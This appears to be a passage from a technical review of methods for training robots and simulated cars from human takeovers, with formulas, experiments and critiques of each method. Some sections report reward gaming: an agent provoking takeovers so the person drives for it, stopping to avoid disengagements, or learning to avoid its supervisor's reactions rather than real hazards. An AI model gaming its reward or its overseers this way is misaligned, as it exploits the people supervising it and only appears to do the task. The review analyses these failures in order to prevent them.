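They suggest two reasons. The real sensors were noisier, and processing the images delayed decisions by up to 0.3 or 0.4 seconds, so the drone reacted to what it had seen three or four steps earlier. For safety, the person stood by in every test, so the real drone's collision rate without help is unknown.

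### When it pays to be rescued

A robot can gain by provoking takeovers if the penalty is too small. If b had been 1, a step of perfect flying by the supervisor would have been worth 6 points and a step of hovering only 5. A drone that couldn't make progress by itself could then have earned more by flying at a wall until someone took over. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) describes the same danger for a car, which might learn to steer off the road so that the person has to drive, and calls this abusing human intervention.

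Parnichkun, Dailey and Yamashita (2022), in *ReIL*, trace the problem to how algorithms calculate action values. The value of the robot's last action before a takeover includes the rewards that follow, and the person earns those. They accept that IARL's penalty prevents the robot from exploiting this, but they regard it as a workaround. Their method ends the calculation at the takeover:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · (1 − Ω) · Q(s′, π(s′))

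Ω is 1 if a takeover starts or the task ends, and 0 otherwise. When it is 1, the second term disappears, and nothing the person does afterwards can improve the value of the robot's mistake. At a takeover the robot receives a fixed reward r_int in place of its usual one, which has to satisfy

r_int < min R / (1 − γ)

The right-hand side is the return the robot would get from earning the worst possible reward at every step forever. With γ = 0.95 and a worst reward of −1 per step, that is −20, so the reward for a takeover must be below −20. If every step earns +1, the limit is +20, and a takeover reward of 0 is low enough. Parnichkun and colleagues used +1 per step and 0 for a takeover on their real robot, plus a bonus for finishing the task.

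ReIL also trains the policy to imitate the person's commands and, with a tenth of the weight, the robot's own past actions. This keeps the policy close to actions that the person or the robot has already tried, so the robot can learn from stored data without new runs.

In tests on cart-pole, a standard simulated problem in which a cart has to keep a pole upright, ReIL succeeded in all 20 runs. So did HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), which only imitates the takeovers. A modified version of IARL succeeded in 16, but it used a different learning algorithm and a simpler reward than the original, so this is weak evidence against IARL itself.

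The difference was clearer on a real wheeled robot that had to drive around obstacles. Learning from the same recordings, ReIL's policy needed 0.27 supervised steps per run and HG-DAgger's needed 1.00. With HG-DAgger, the robot also swayed more from side to side as corrections accumulated. It had learned to recover from bad positions but not to avoid them. Parnichkun and colleagues did not run IARL on this robot.

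ReIL assumes that the person has a fixed idea of which actions are acceptable in each state and takes over exactly when the robot departs from it. This is a strong assumption because the rule for r_int penalizes any takeover, including one over a matter of taste, more than the worst driving the person would tolerate.

Researchers still cut off the value at a takeover. *ForceRFT* (2026), a method for robot arms, does this and also excludes the person's steps from value learning, using the person's corrections only as examples to imitate.

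### Deciding how far to trust the person's steering

Off-policy algorithms avoid part of the credit problem, because they learn the value of the command that reached the wheels, whoever gave it. *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Hug-DRL (human-guidance-based deep reinforcement learning), which uses this property. Their *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI* (2023) reports the full experiments, with 40 participants.

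The participants sat at a driving simulator while a car learned to overtake other vehicles. They took control by turning the steering wheel more than five degrees and gave back control by keeping the wheel still for 0.2 seconds.

In this setup, one network learns action values and another learns the policy. The value network may discover that the person's swerve was an excellent move. But the policy network improves its own command in small steps, and it can get stuck at a local optimum far from that swerve. Hug-DRL therefore adds imitation, so that the policy network minimises

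−Q(s, μ(s)) + ω · (a − μ(s))²

for steps on which the person steered, where a is the person's command. In IARL the weight of the imitation was fixed. Here it depends on how much better the person's command seems to be than the robot's:

ω = λ^k · (max[exp(Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ(s))), 1] − 1)

If the value network rates the person's steering one point above the robot's, the expression in brackets is 1.7, and at two points it is 6.4. If the network rates the person's steering lower, the expression is 0 and the robot doesn't copy the person. The factor λ is slightly below 1 and k counts training episodes, so the person's influence fades over time. With λ = 0.99, it would fall to 13% of its initial strength after 200 episodes.

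Hug-DRL thus allows for the person's mistakes, provided that the value network can detect them. Detecting them may be hardest early in training, when the network has been trained on little data and λ^k gives the person the most weight.

Hug-DRL also differs from IARL in applying the takeover penalty only on the first step of a takeover. That is the only step at which the person has clearly judged something harmful, since they may keep holding the wheel for a while after the danger has passed.

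In one experiment, 15 participants helped already trained cars for ten episodes, and the cars then drove alone for 20. Hug-DRL's average reward in those 20 episodes was 0.92. A version with the penalty but no imitation got 0.19, although it had done as well as Hug-DRL while people were helping. This fits IARL's 42%, since in both cases a vehicle that hadn't imitated its supervisor did much worse alone.

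Imitating a person too closely can also leave a robot worse off than training it without human help. In five driving scenarios that the cars hadn't seen in training, a car trained with Hug-DRL completed every test, and one trained without human help completed 84.6%. A car trained with a method derived from IARL, which gave imitation of the person a fixed weight, completed only 65.3%. Wu and colleagues suggest that people's bad actions disturbed that car's training. They had adapted IARL to a different algorithm, so the 65.3% doesn't measure how well the original method performs.

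Wu and colleagues also conclude that participants need no particular skill. Ten people who had practised for 30 minutes or more produced an average training reward of −0.21, and ten who hadn't practised produced −0.48. The difference was not significant (p = 0.11), but with groups this small, the test could miss a substantial effect of skill.

A follow-up to Hug-DRL, *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021), rates the quality of human guidance when choosing which stored experience to learn from. It also trains a model of the person's behaviour to reduce their workload. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) also addresses imperfect guidance, in this case for a robot arm. It treats the person's actions as a constraint on the policy, but lets the robot depart from them in states where it has learned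 something better.

### Predicting the next takeover

A robot can also learn to predict takeovers and plan to avoid them. Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) did this in *LaND* with a wheeled robot on suburban pavements. A person walked nearby with a remote control and switched off the autonomy (a *disengagement*) when the robot hit something or headed into the street or a driveway. The person then put it back on the pavement and let it continue. There were 1,926 disengagements over 17.4 kilometres, or one every nine metres on average.

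The method has two parts:

1. A neural network takes the current camera image and a sequence of future steering commands, and predicts the probability of a disengagement at each step.
2. While driving, the robot compares a large number of such sequences, picks the one with the lowest total probability, carries out its first command and then plans again.

The planner can also penalize departures from a desired heading, for instance at a junction. The test routes had no junctions, so Kahn and colleagues left out this penalty, and the robot's only goal was to avoid disengagements.

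LaND doesn't have to assign credit to individual actions, because it learns directly which sequences end in a takeover. Takeovers are rare in the data, so half of each training batch consists of sequences that end in one. If a sequence extends past the takeover, the program fills the remaining steps with random commands and labels each one "disengaged", so the network learns that no command can undo a failure.

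In a test on 2.3 kilometres of unfamiliar pavement, the robot using LaND drove an average of 87.5 metres before a person had to step in. It averaged 13.4 metres with a cloned policy and 2.0 with ordinary reinforcement learning, which used a reward of −1 for each disengagement. The reinforcement learning method had the same data and much the same signal as LaND, so prediction and planning seem to account for much of LaND's success. But that method normally explores for itself, which it couldn't do with a fixed set of recordings, and Kahn and colleagues had to rebuild it without the original code.

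After further training on data from a 1.3-kilometre stretch, the average distance on that stretch rose from 101 to 218 metres, so more supervised driving helped, at least on a familiar route.

LaND assumes that a robot that avoids disengagements is doing its job. That was reasonable because the planner controlled only the steering. A robot that also controlled its speed could have avoided disengagements by stopping. The person doesn't need to drive well, since the method never copies their commands, but they do need to watch the robot all the time. Kahn and colleagues call this tedious and costly, and suggest that the robot should learn when to ask for attention.

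*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) applies a similar idea to a robot hand that also has a task reward. A network predicts takeovers, and the prediction affects only the choice of actions, not the reward or the action values. Setting the prediction's weight to zero removes its influence completely, so a wrong prediction can't distort what the robot has learned about the task.

### The takeover as the only reward

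*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) goes back to ordinary action values but drops the task reward. The last step before a takeover gets −1 and every other step gets 0. An off-policy algorithm maximises the discounted sum of these rewards, so the robot learns to postpone or avoid takeovers. The person's commands go into the replay buffer with everything else, but RLIF doesn't treat them as correct, as PVP4Real, the corridor robot's algorithm, does.

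The reasoning is that people often recognise a mistake more easily than they can correct it. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that imitates this driver learns to brake at the last moment, whereas one that tries to avoid takeovers learns to stay out of such situations.

RLIF therefore makes no assumption about how well the person drives, but it makes one about when they step in. In its model, the person intervenes with probability β, for example 95%, if

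Q_ref(s, a_human) > Q_ref(s, a_robot) + δ

and with probability 1 − β otherwise. Q_ref represents the person's judgement of what is good, which may be better than their own driving. The margin δ is how much worse the robot's action has to be before they react.

Under these assumptions, Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. For DAgger, the limit is the gap between the best policy and the person's own driving, plus an error term. For RLIF, it is the smaller of that gap and the gap between the best policy and the driving the person would approve of, plus an error term. If the best policy has a value of 10, the person's driving 6, and the driving they would approve of 9, then DAgger's policy could fall short by up to 4 and RLIF's by up to 1, ignoring the error terms.

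The experiments support this, although none involved navigation. In a simulated walking task, the supervisor scored about 20% of what a good policy achieves. RLIF reached 103% when the supervisor intervened according to the model. It reached 19% when takeovers came at random, and HG-DAgger reached 12%. Most of the information therefore came from the timing of the takeovers. With a person supervising a real robot arm, RLIF learned to insert a peg with 100% success in 20 minutes, including resets.

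Later work has mainly changed where the penalty goes. *Res-HIL* (2026), which trains a robot hand, spreads it over several steps before the takeover. For example, the last three steps before a takeover might get penalties of −0.25, −0.5 and −1, in that order. It penalizes only the first few takeovers in an episode, so that the penalties in a bad run don't outweigh the task reward.

*ROVE* (2026) found that the start of a takeover can also be misleading. A person taking over a humanoid robot must first align their movements with the robot's, so ROVE places the penalty after this adjustment. Moving the penalty to the start of the takeover cut the success rate at wiping a whiteboard from 65% to 50%, because the algorithm then treated the adjustment as part of the recovery.

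### Does the robot learn about hazards or about its supervisor?

Critics can object that penalising takeovers teaches a robot to avoid its supervisor's reactions and not the hazards themselves. A robot that has never had a collision can learn only which situations make a person grab the controls. It may learn to avoid harmless places if the supervisor is nervous, and it won't learn to avoid glass doors if the supervisor never notices them.

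IARL's drone showed some signs of this. It kept further from obstacles than the others, and the simulated expert sometimes took over when the drone would have avoided the collision by itself. A larger penalty may strengthen the effect. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), a simulated running robot became safer as the penalty for automatic interventions grew, but it also earned less reward.

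Parnichkun and colleagues reply that avoiding takeovers makes learning easier, because it keeps the robot in acceptable states and leaves it less to explore. This is convincing only if the states the supervisor considers acceptable are close to those that are safe. The best test is to remove the supervisor and see whether the robot still avoids collisions. IARL's drone passed this test in ten simulated layouts, but the car trained with a similar method failed about a third of its tests.

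Another option is to make the penalty depend on what the robot was doing. By the time a slow supervisor takes over, the robot may already be correcting its mistake, and a fixed penalty would punish the correction. The 2022 paper on human–AI copilots therefore penalizes only the first step of a takeover and bases the penalty on how much the robot's command differs from the person's. If the robot is already turning the same way as the person, the penalty is close to zero. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) uses the same rule for driving and reports that it works better than a fixed penalty.

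In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for the cause of each takeover before learning from it. They analysed 2,843 robotaxi disengagements in Beijing and Guangzhou and rebuilt typical cases in a simulator. Their program works backwards from the takeover and checks whether every nearby vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian moved as the car's past training would predict. The first unexpected movement counts as the cause. If there is none, the program treats the takeover as casual and ignores it. Otherwise, the car trains in simulation on variations of the scene built around the moment that movement began.

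The choice of that moment mattered a lot. In tests where a pedestrian or cyclist rushed across the road, a car trained directly on replays of the takeovers still collided 45% of the time. A car trained from randomly chosen moments collided in 12% of tests but got stuck in 39%, the excessive caution that the objection predicts. When the program chose the moment, the car had no collisions and passed 82% of tests. Starting from the takeover itself barely helped, because the mistake had usually happened earlier.

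Zhou and colleagues tested the program on 2,400 frames of normal driving, treating each as a takeover, and it correctly found no cause in 92.5% of them. Real casual takeovers would be a harder test. The program also detects only surprises caused by other road users, so if the car drives badly in a familiar situation, the program will misclassify a justified takeover as casual.

Two recent driving methods rely less on penalties. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) reconstructs the scenes of takeovers in simulation and trains the car there by trial and error, so the collision that the person prevented can happen in simulation. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) looks for a revision of the car's recorded path before the takeover that scores clearly better, and trains the car on the new path if it finds one. With 11,162 real takeovers, this raised the success rate in driving tests from 70.9% to 81.6%,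 while imitating the drivers directly raised it to 75.3%. The scores come from a model trained partly on the same takeovers, so the drivers' habits can still influence which path counts as better.

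## How can a robot learn from takeovers without a reward?

In RLIF, each takeover gives the robot a reward of −1, which it adds up like any other reward. PVP4Real, the corridor robot's algorithm, learns without rewards. It treats the person's command as right and the robot's as wrong, and works out the value of everything else from that. It builds on earlier methods, the first of which only copied the person.

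### Copying only the corrections

HG-DAgger, which ReIL beat on a real wheeled robot, learns only from the person's commands during takeovers. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) developed it because DAgger is awkward for human teachers. In one common version, a weighted coin toss at every step decides whether the expert's command or the robot's reaches the wheels. The car therefore responds to the person's steering only some of the time. This feels like lag, and people tend to react to lag by overcorrecting.

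With HG-DAgger, the person decides when to take over and keeps full control until they hand it back. Training has three steps:

1. The program clones a first policy from ordinary demonstrations.
2. The policy drives while the person watches. The program records the person's commands during takeovers and discards the robot's own driving.
3. The program adds these commands to the demonstrations, retrains the policy and goes back to step 2.

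Kelly and colleagues tried this on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars on a two-lane road. A safety driver sat in the car, while a second person who could see the simulated obstacles supervised it with a separate steering wheel. All the policies started from 10,000 recorded commands and got up to 10,000 more over five rounds of training. In the tests, the policy trained by cloning alone hit one obstacle and left the road six times. DAgger's policy hit one obstacle and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. There were only five obstacle layouts, and Kelly and colleagues warn that the data are too limited to be statistically convincing.

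HG-DAgger also estimates where its policy is likely to fail. The policy is a group of neural networks, and the more their commands differ, the greater the policy's *doubt*. The program records the doubt at each takeover and uses the average of the last quarter of the recorded values as a threshold. In simulation, cars that started in states with doubt below the threshold collided about once every 1,600 metres, and cars that started above it collided about once every 130 metres. HG-DAgger therefore uses takeovers to learn about risk as well as steering, although it doesn't use the risk estimate to change how the robot drives.

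### Learning when nobody intervenes

Suppose a robot comes to a fork. The left branch leads to a tight corner where the person always takes over and drives it out, and the right branch leads straight to the goal. HG-DAgger records only the way out of the corner, so a robot that goes right fits the data no better than one that always goes left and then copies the escape perfectly, even though the person has to rescue the second robot every time. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses an example like this to show that HG-DAgger can be arbitrarily bad at avoiding takeovers.

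Their own method, EIL (Expert Intervention Learning), also uses the rest of the recording. As Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, first argued, a person who doesn't intervene is showing that the robot's driving is good enough, even if they would have driven differently. EIL learns a cost C(s, a) for each action, where lower is better, and applies a different rule to each part of the recording:

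- While the robot drives unchallenged, its actions should have a cost of 0 or less.
- In the last few steps before a takeover, its actions should have a cost above 0.
- During a takeover, the person's action should have a lower cost than any other action.

Each step that breaks a rule adds a penalty equal to the size of the violation. For example, an unchallenged step with a cost of 0.3 adds 0.3. Training minimises the total penalty, and the robot then chooses the action with the lowest cost in each state.

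Someone has to decide how many steps before a takeover count as bad. Spencer and colleagues chose 15 because their car planned 15 steps, or about three metres, ahead. By the time the person reacted, the car had usually been heading towards trouble for about 15 steps.

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a real one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right turn. EIL needed more human driving than HG-DAgger before the car reliably avoided collisions, 311 steps compared with 223. But HG-DAgger's car weaved from side to side. After 24 rounds, its steering was about 1.6 times as jerky as that of EIL's car, which drove almost as smoothly as the person. They explain that HG-DAgger had learned largely from abrupt rescues, while EIL had also learned from the smooth stretches in between. Parnichkun and colleagues saw similar swaying in their robot.

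Both methods learned from about a minute of human driving, but the car had little to learn. It was given its position on a map and chose among 64 ready-made manoeuvres. Its cost function was a weighted sum of five features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, so training had to find only five weights. The corridor robot has no map and must learn from raw images.

### From costs to proxy values

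EIL labels each step separately, so someone has to choose how many steps before a takeover to label as bad. Action values could remove this choice, because repeated updates carry consequences back to earlier steps. One way to learn these values would be to give the person's actions a reward of +1 and the actions they override a reward of −1.

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, tried giving a reward of +1 for the person's action and −1 for the robot's, and the policy learned nothing useful. A value update needs the state that followed the action. During a takeover, the robot's action isn't carried out and the next state results from the person's command, so the program can use only the +1. The robot can then collect positive rewards by driving so badly that the person never gives back control. RLIF avoids this problem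 by attaching its −1 to the last step before the takeover, which the robot did carry out.

The alternative is to leave out the reward and set the action values directly. The result is a *proxy value*, which reflects what the person seems to prefer instead of a sum of future rewards. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* introduced an early version, HACO (Human-AI Copilot Optimization), for simulated cars. At each takeover step, HACO minimises

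Q(s, a_robot) − Q(s, a_human)

which lowers the value of the robot's command and raises that of the person's. Ordinary updates with the reward removed then carry these values to other steps. HACO also gives the robot a bonus for varying its actions, so that it explores whatever the person allows. To stop the robot from provoking takeovers, it trains a second value network on their cost and subtracts the result.

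PVP (Proxy Value Propagation), which Peng, Mo and colleagues first presented in 2023, drops the bonus and the second network. It gives the two commands fixed targets and minimises

(Q(s, a_human) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_robot) + 1)²

Multiplying this out shows how it differs from HACO:

Q(s, a_human)² + Q(s, a_robot)² + 2 + 2 · [Q(s, a_robot) − Q(s, a_human)]

HACO minimises the expression in square brackets. On its own, moving the two values further apart always makes that expression smaller. The squared terms stop the values at +1 and −1.

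The limit matters most when people give extreme commands. With a gamepad, they tend to push the stick as far as it will go, and HACO keeps raising the value of such commands. Peng and colleagues had people train cars in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and then tested the cars alone on new roads. Cars trained with HACO reached their destination in 0% of tests when people had used a gamepad, 14% with a keyboard and 36% with a steering wheel. Cars trained with PVP reached it in 92%, 86% and 81% of tests, respectively.

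Removing parts of PVP shows which ones matter. Without the updates that carry values between steps, success after keyboard training fell from 86% to 22%. Adding the simulator's own reward didn't help, with success at 76%. In another simulator, CARLA, success fell from 73% to 33% when the program threw away the steps where the human didn't take over, which supports EIL's idea that these steps contain useful information. The reduced versions seem to have had only one training run each, so only the large differences mean much.

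PVP's robot also always takes the action it rates highest, while HACO's varies its actions at random. People found it tiring to watch for and correct the random movements. In a small user study, five students with driving licences trained cars with four methods in random order, and then rated each method from 1 to 5:

| Method | Car did what they intended | Car learned well | Training was relaxing |
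|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| IWR | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| HACO | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| PVP | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

IWR (Intervention Weighted Regression) imitates both the robot's driving and the person's, giving extra weight to the takeovers. Training with it was nearly as relaxing as with PVP, although the car learned less well. HACO was the most stressful method, which fits the complaints about random movements, even though its cars learned better than HG-DAgger's. Five people are too few to say much about the smaller differences.

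### PVP4Real's three losses

PVP trains its policy only to choose actions with high values, while PVP4Real also trains the policy to copy the person directly. PVP4Real trains two neural networks, one for the values and one for the policy, using three *losses*, or quantities that training is meant to reduce.

The first loss labels the two commands at each takeover step:

J_Q = I(s) · [(Q(s, a_human) − B)² + (Q(s, a_robot) + B)²]

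Here, I(s) is the takeover flag and B is a positive constant, which Peng and colleagues set to 1 for the corridor robot. The formula is the same as PVP's.

The second loss spreads the labels to other steps through *temporal-difference learning*, the value update described earlier, but without the reward:

J_TD = (Q(s, a) − γQ̂(s′, π(s′)))²

Here a is the command that reached the wheels, whether the human or the policy gave it, and π(s′) is the command the current policy would choose in the next state. Q̂ is a copy of the value network that changes more slowly, which keeps the target stable. The published formula uses the highest value among all possible next commands. There are infinitely many of these, so in practice the target uses the policy's own choice in place of the best one.

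The third loss is behaviour cloning during takeovers:

J_BC = −I(s) · log π(a_human | s)

J_BC is small when the policy is likely to give the person's command. The value network minimises J_Q + J_TD, and the policy network minimises −Q(s, π(s)) + J_BC. Training therefore moves the policy toward commands with high values while keeping it close to what the person did.

Suppose B is 1 and γ is 0.9. The corridor robot rolls towards the box for two steps without any intervention. At the third step it proposes to go straight on, and the person takes over and turns left. In that state, "left" gets the label +1 and "straight on" gets −1. The two earlier steps have no labels, so their targets depend on what the policy would now do at the third step:

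| Step | Target while the policy still picks "straight on" | Target once it picks "left" |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover step, policy's choice | −1 | +1 |
| One step earlier | 0.9 × −1 = −0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = +0.9 |
| Two steps earlier | 0.9 × −0.9 = −0.81 | 0.9 × 0.9 = +0.81 |

Both columns use the same recording, and only the policy has changed. Approaching the box is bad as long as the robot would hit it, and becomes acceptable once the robot knows how to turn away. In RLIF, by contrast, the last step before the takeover keeps its −1 even after the robot has learned what to do next.

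The values in a trained network will not match these targets exactly. For example, both value losses apply to the person's left turn, because it has a label and the robot also carried it out. The first loss pulls its value towards the label of +1. If the policy would make another bad choice one step later, with a value of −1, the second loss pulls the left turn's value towards −0.9. With equal weights, it settles at 0.05. This is still well above the value of "straight on", which has only its label of −1 as a target because the robot never carried it out.

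In the right-hand column, once the robot has learned to turn, approaching the box has a value of +0.9, while a clear stretch of corridor that leads to no labelled step has a value of about 0. Taken literally, these values give the robot a reason to drive towards boxes. On the fork described earlier, they could also lead it to favour the corner from which the person once rescued it. In practice, the labels are probably more evenly spread. For instance, PVP's participants drove the first one or two runs themselves, which puts labels of +1 on ordinary stretches too. But nothing in the three losses prevents this problem, and they no longer include HACO's separate penalty for takeovers.

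The labels can also cancel out. If the robot proposes the same left turn as the person, perhaps because the takeover has lasted longer than necessary, the first loss pulls the value of that turn towards both +1 and −1, and it ends up near 0. Cloning still favours the left turn in this case, which may be part of its benefit. Peng and colleagues justify cloning more generally, because it keeps the policy close to actions in the data.

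Tests of PVP4Real in MetaDrive used a simulated expert that took over whenever it assigned too low a probability to the robot's action. PVP4Real completed the task more often than two earlier methods, EIL and HACO, and needed fewer interventions than a third, PVP.

### Results on real robots

Including computing and work on the hardware, the corridor robot's seven minutes of supervised training (2,000 steps) took no more than 15 minutes in all. (The Peng and colleagues project page gives 20 minutes for navigation.) The team then ran 20 trials of each task without help from a person, and compared the robot with one trained by behaviour cloning:

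| Navigation task | PVP4Real | Cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Driving down an empty corridor | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Passing static obstacles | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Passing a moving person | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Emergency stop | 1.00 | 0.60 |

In the emergency stop test, a person stepped into view in front of the robot and left after two seconds. The robot had to stop at once and then drive on, so it would fail if it stayed still.

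The difference is largest in the empty corridor, even though that should be the easiest task. The covariate shift described earlier probably explains this. The difference with static obstacles, 17 successes against 10, is less certain. If the two policies were equally good, a difference at least this large would still occur in about 1 in 25 comparisons. Peng and colleagues also don't report how much the results vary between training runs.

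In a second experiment, robots learned to follow a person across an empty car park at a distance of about four metres. A robot failed if it lost sight of the person, came closer than one metre or fell more than five metres behind. The team trained the delivery robot and a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, again with 2,000 steps each:

| The person's movement | Delivery robot: PVP4Real | Delivery robot: cloning | Go2: PVP4Real | Go2: cloning |
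|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Curve to the left | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Curve to the right | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sudden stop | 0.85 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Sharp turn | not reported | not reported | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Following a person is easier to learn than driving down the corridor, because an existing detector finds the person in the image. For each of the last five frames, the policy gets only the position and size of a box around the person and whether the detector found them.

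Nobody demonstrated the sharp turn in training. When the person walked off sideways, the cloned policy lost them and turned the wrong way in every trial. Its demonstrations contained few moments when the person was out of view, because a competent driver rarely lets that happen. The robot trained with takeovers had lost people before and had learned to tell from recent frames which way to turn.

On real robots, Peng and colleagues compared PVP4Real only with behaviour cloning. Their results therefore show that learning with takeovers beat learning from demonstrations, but not how much the proxy values contributed. HG-DAgger, which also learns from states that the robot reaches through its own mistakes, might have done nearly as well in the corridor.

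### PPL: learning from the crash that didn't happen

PVP4Real spreads a correction to the steps before a takeover. The steps that would have come after it are missing, because the person steered away in time. If the robot later gets closer to a box than the person ever let it, it has no correction for that position and may well repeat its mistake. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, fill this gap by predicting the missing steps. Their method, PPL, works like this in the driving simulator:

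1. Once a second, the program predicts where the car will go over the next ten steps if it keeps repeating its proposed action. It shows this path to the person as a row of dots.
2. If the path leads to a crash or off the road, the person takes over.
3. At each step of the takeover, the program predicts the next L states the car would have reached with its own action.
4. For the current state and each predicted one, it records that the person's action is better than the car's.

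With L = 4, every step of human driving thus produces five comparisons. PPL trains the policy on them with a version of the Bradley–Terry model:

P(human action preferred) = σ(β log π(a_human | s) − β log π(a_robot | s))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and β sets how strongly a difference in the policy's probabilities affects the chance that an action is the preferred one. With β = 0.1, as in the experiments, a policy that is ten times as likely to turn left as to go straight gives "left" a 56% chance of being the preferred action. Training raises this chance in all the recorded states, and also teaches the policy to copy the person's actions in the states they drove through. PPL has no value network because it spreads the correction through the predicted states instead.

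The difficulty is that the person chose their action for the current state. A gentle left turn two metres from a box may be far too weak half a metre from it. A larger L covers more of the states in which the robot could go wrong, but the copied correction also fits them less well. Cai and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the robot can do than the person:

gap = O(√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist)

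ε measures how imperfectly the policy has learned the comparisons, δ_pref measures how badly the copied corrections fit the predicted states, and δ_dist measures how much the states in the comparisons differ from those the robot visits by itself. Increasing L raises δ_pref and lowers δ_dist. In the driving experiments, L = 4 (0.4 seconds) worked best.

Five students supervised the training with a gamepad or keyboard. After 10,000 steps, the cars drove alone on new roads:

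| Method | Steps driven by the person | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% |
| PVP | 4,900 | 46% |
| IWR | 5,200 | 23% |
| HACO | 6,300 | 11% |
| EIL | 6,900 | 1% |

Training with PPL took 12 minutes. PVP's 46% is lower than the earlier figures because the cars in those figures trained for four times as many steps.

With a simulated expert that succeeded in 83% of tests, PPL succeeded in 80% after 6,000 steps, 1,200 of them driven by the expert. PVP succeeded in 56% after 10,000 steps, 2,500 of them driven by the expert. The expert used the same rule for taking over with every method, so the improvement must come from how PPL learns and not from the row of dots on the screen. PPL also beat PVP on two tasks with simulated robot arms, by 80% to 58% at wiping a whiteboard and by 51% to 35% at placing a ring over a peg.

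The comparisons work only in combination with cloning. In another test with the simulated expert, the full method reached 81%, cloning alone 42% and the comparisons alone 4%. Copying the expert's action into the predicted states, without marking the robot's action as worse, gave 36%, less than not using those states at all. The copied action is often wrong in detail, so it seems more useful to treat it as better than the robot's planned action than to imitate it.

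PPL can work with less accurate predictions. A simple model of the car's motion that treated all other traffic as stationary still gave 78%. PPL also outperformed the other methods when Cai and colleagues added random errors of up to 25% to the predicted driving states. They haven't tested it on a real robot, where the program would have to predict camera images or work from a more compact description of the scene.

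Most of these comparisons come from one research group. Bolei Zhou is an author of HACO, PVP, PVP4Real and PPL, and each new method beat the older ones in the group's own tests. EIL's 1% in particular is weak evidence of how well EIL can perform. Its developers gave it a few well-chosen features, and the result depends on how many steps before a takeover count as bad, a setting that Peng and colleagues say needs careful tuning.

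### Is the person right, and does silence mean approval?

All of these methods assume that the person's command is good. PVP4Real gives it the highest value, EIL gives it the lowest cost, and HG-DAgger copies it. Hug-DRL could stop copying a person whose steering led to low rewards. A robot without a reward can't do this, because its values come from the same takeovers it would have to check. Peng, Mo and colleagues suggest adding a simple cost, for instance for collisions, to penalise bad demonstrations. That would bring back a small part of the reward the method was designed to avoid, but a collision is much easier to define than good driving.

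The second assumption is that the person steps in whenever they should. In the PVP paper, Peng and colleagues show how the two kinds of human error add up during training. The expected number of undesired actions, with later ones discounted, is at most

(κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

where κ is the chance at any step that the robot does something undesired and the person lets it pass, ε is the chance that the person's own action is undesired, and ψ is the intervention rate. Suppose κ is 1%, ε is 2% and the person drives 37% of the time, as in PVP's keyboard experiment. Missed interventions then contribute 1 percentage point to the numerator and bad steering about 0.7. When the robot has improved and the person drives only 5% of the time, bad steering contributes just 0.1. If κ stays the same, almost all the remaining risk comes from missed interventions, at a stage when the person has little to do and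 may be losing concentration. The formula covers only training, while the person is present.

When the person doesn't catch a mistake, the effect on what the robot learns depends on the method. HG-DAgger and PPL ignore the stretches in which nobody intervenes, so the robot misses a chance to learn but doesn't learn anything false. EIL marks the mistake as good enough unless a takeover soon follows. PVP and PVP4Real don't label unchallenged steps, and the values of those steps depend on what comes next. If the person takes over three steps late, the second loss still pulls those three steps towards negative values at first. If the person never takes over, the mistake takes on the value of whatever follows, which may well be positive.

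Reacting late also causes the opposite error. If the robot is already turning away from the box when the person takes over, PVP4Real labels this correct action −1. HACO's penalty for takeovers allows for such cases, but PVP has no explicit correction for reaction time. Kelly and colleagues advise against using HG-DAgger where people can't recognise and react to danger quickly. PPL's row of dots should help, since it warns the person up to a second ahead.

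Intervening at the first sign of trouble is not best either. Spencer and colleagues varied how readily a simulated expert took over from an EIL car. The car learned best with an expert between the two extremes, because an overeager expert prevented mistakes it could have learned from and an overly patient one hardly corrected it. They also found that inconsistent takeovers limit how good the robot can get. A person can probably stay consistent for the seven minutes that the corridor robot needed. For longer training, the PVP4Real group has developed AIM, in which the robot decides when to ask for help.

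## Who decides when control changes hands?

In most of the experiments so far, a person decided when to take over and when to hand control back. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot policies, calls this *human-gated* intervention. In *robot-gated* intervention, a program decides when the robot needs help and calls the person. The corridor robot would drive unsupervised until the program raised an alarm, perhaps two metres before a box.

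Human gating lets a supervisor use foresight, such as by taking over when someone is about to step out of a doorway, or letting a clumsy turn pass because the robot has recovered from similar ones. But this only works while the supervisor is watching. In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan asked students who trained simulated cars to rate how much concentration each method required, from 1 to 5. Two human-gated methods, PVP and RLIF, scored 4.5 and 4.7, while two robot-gated methods scored 2.0 and 1.6.

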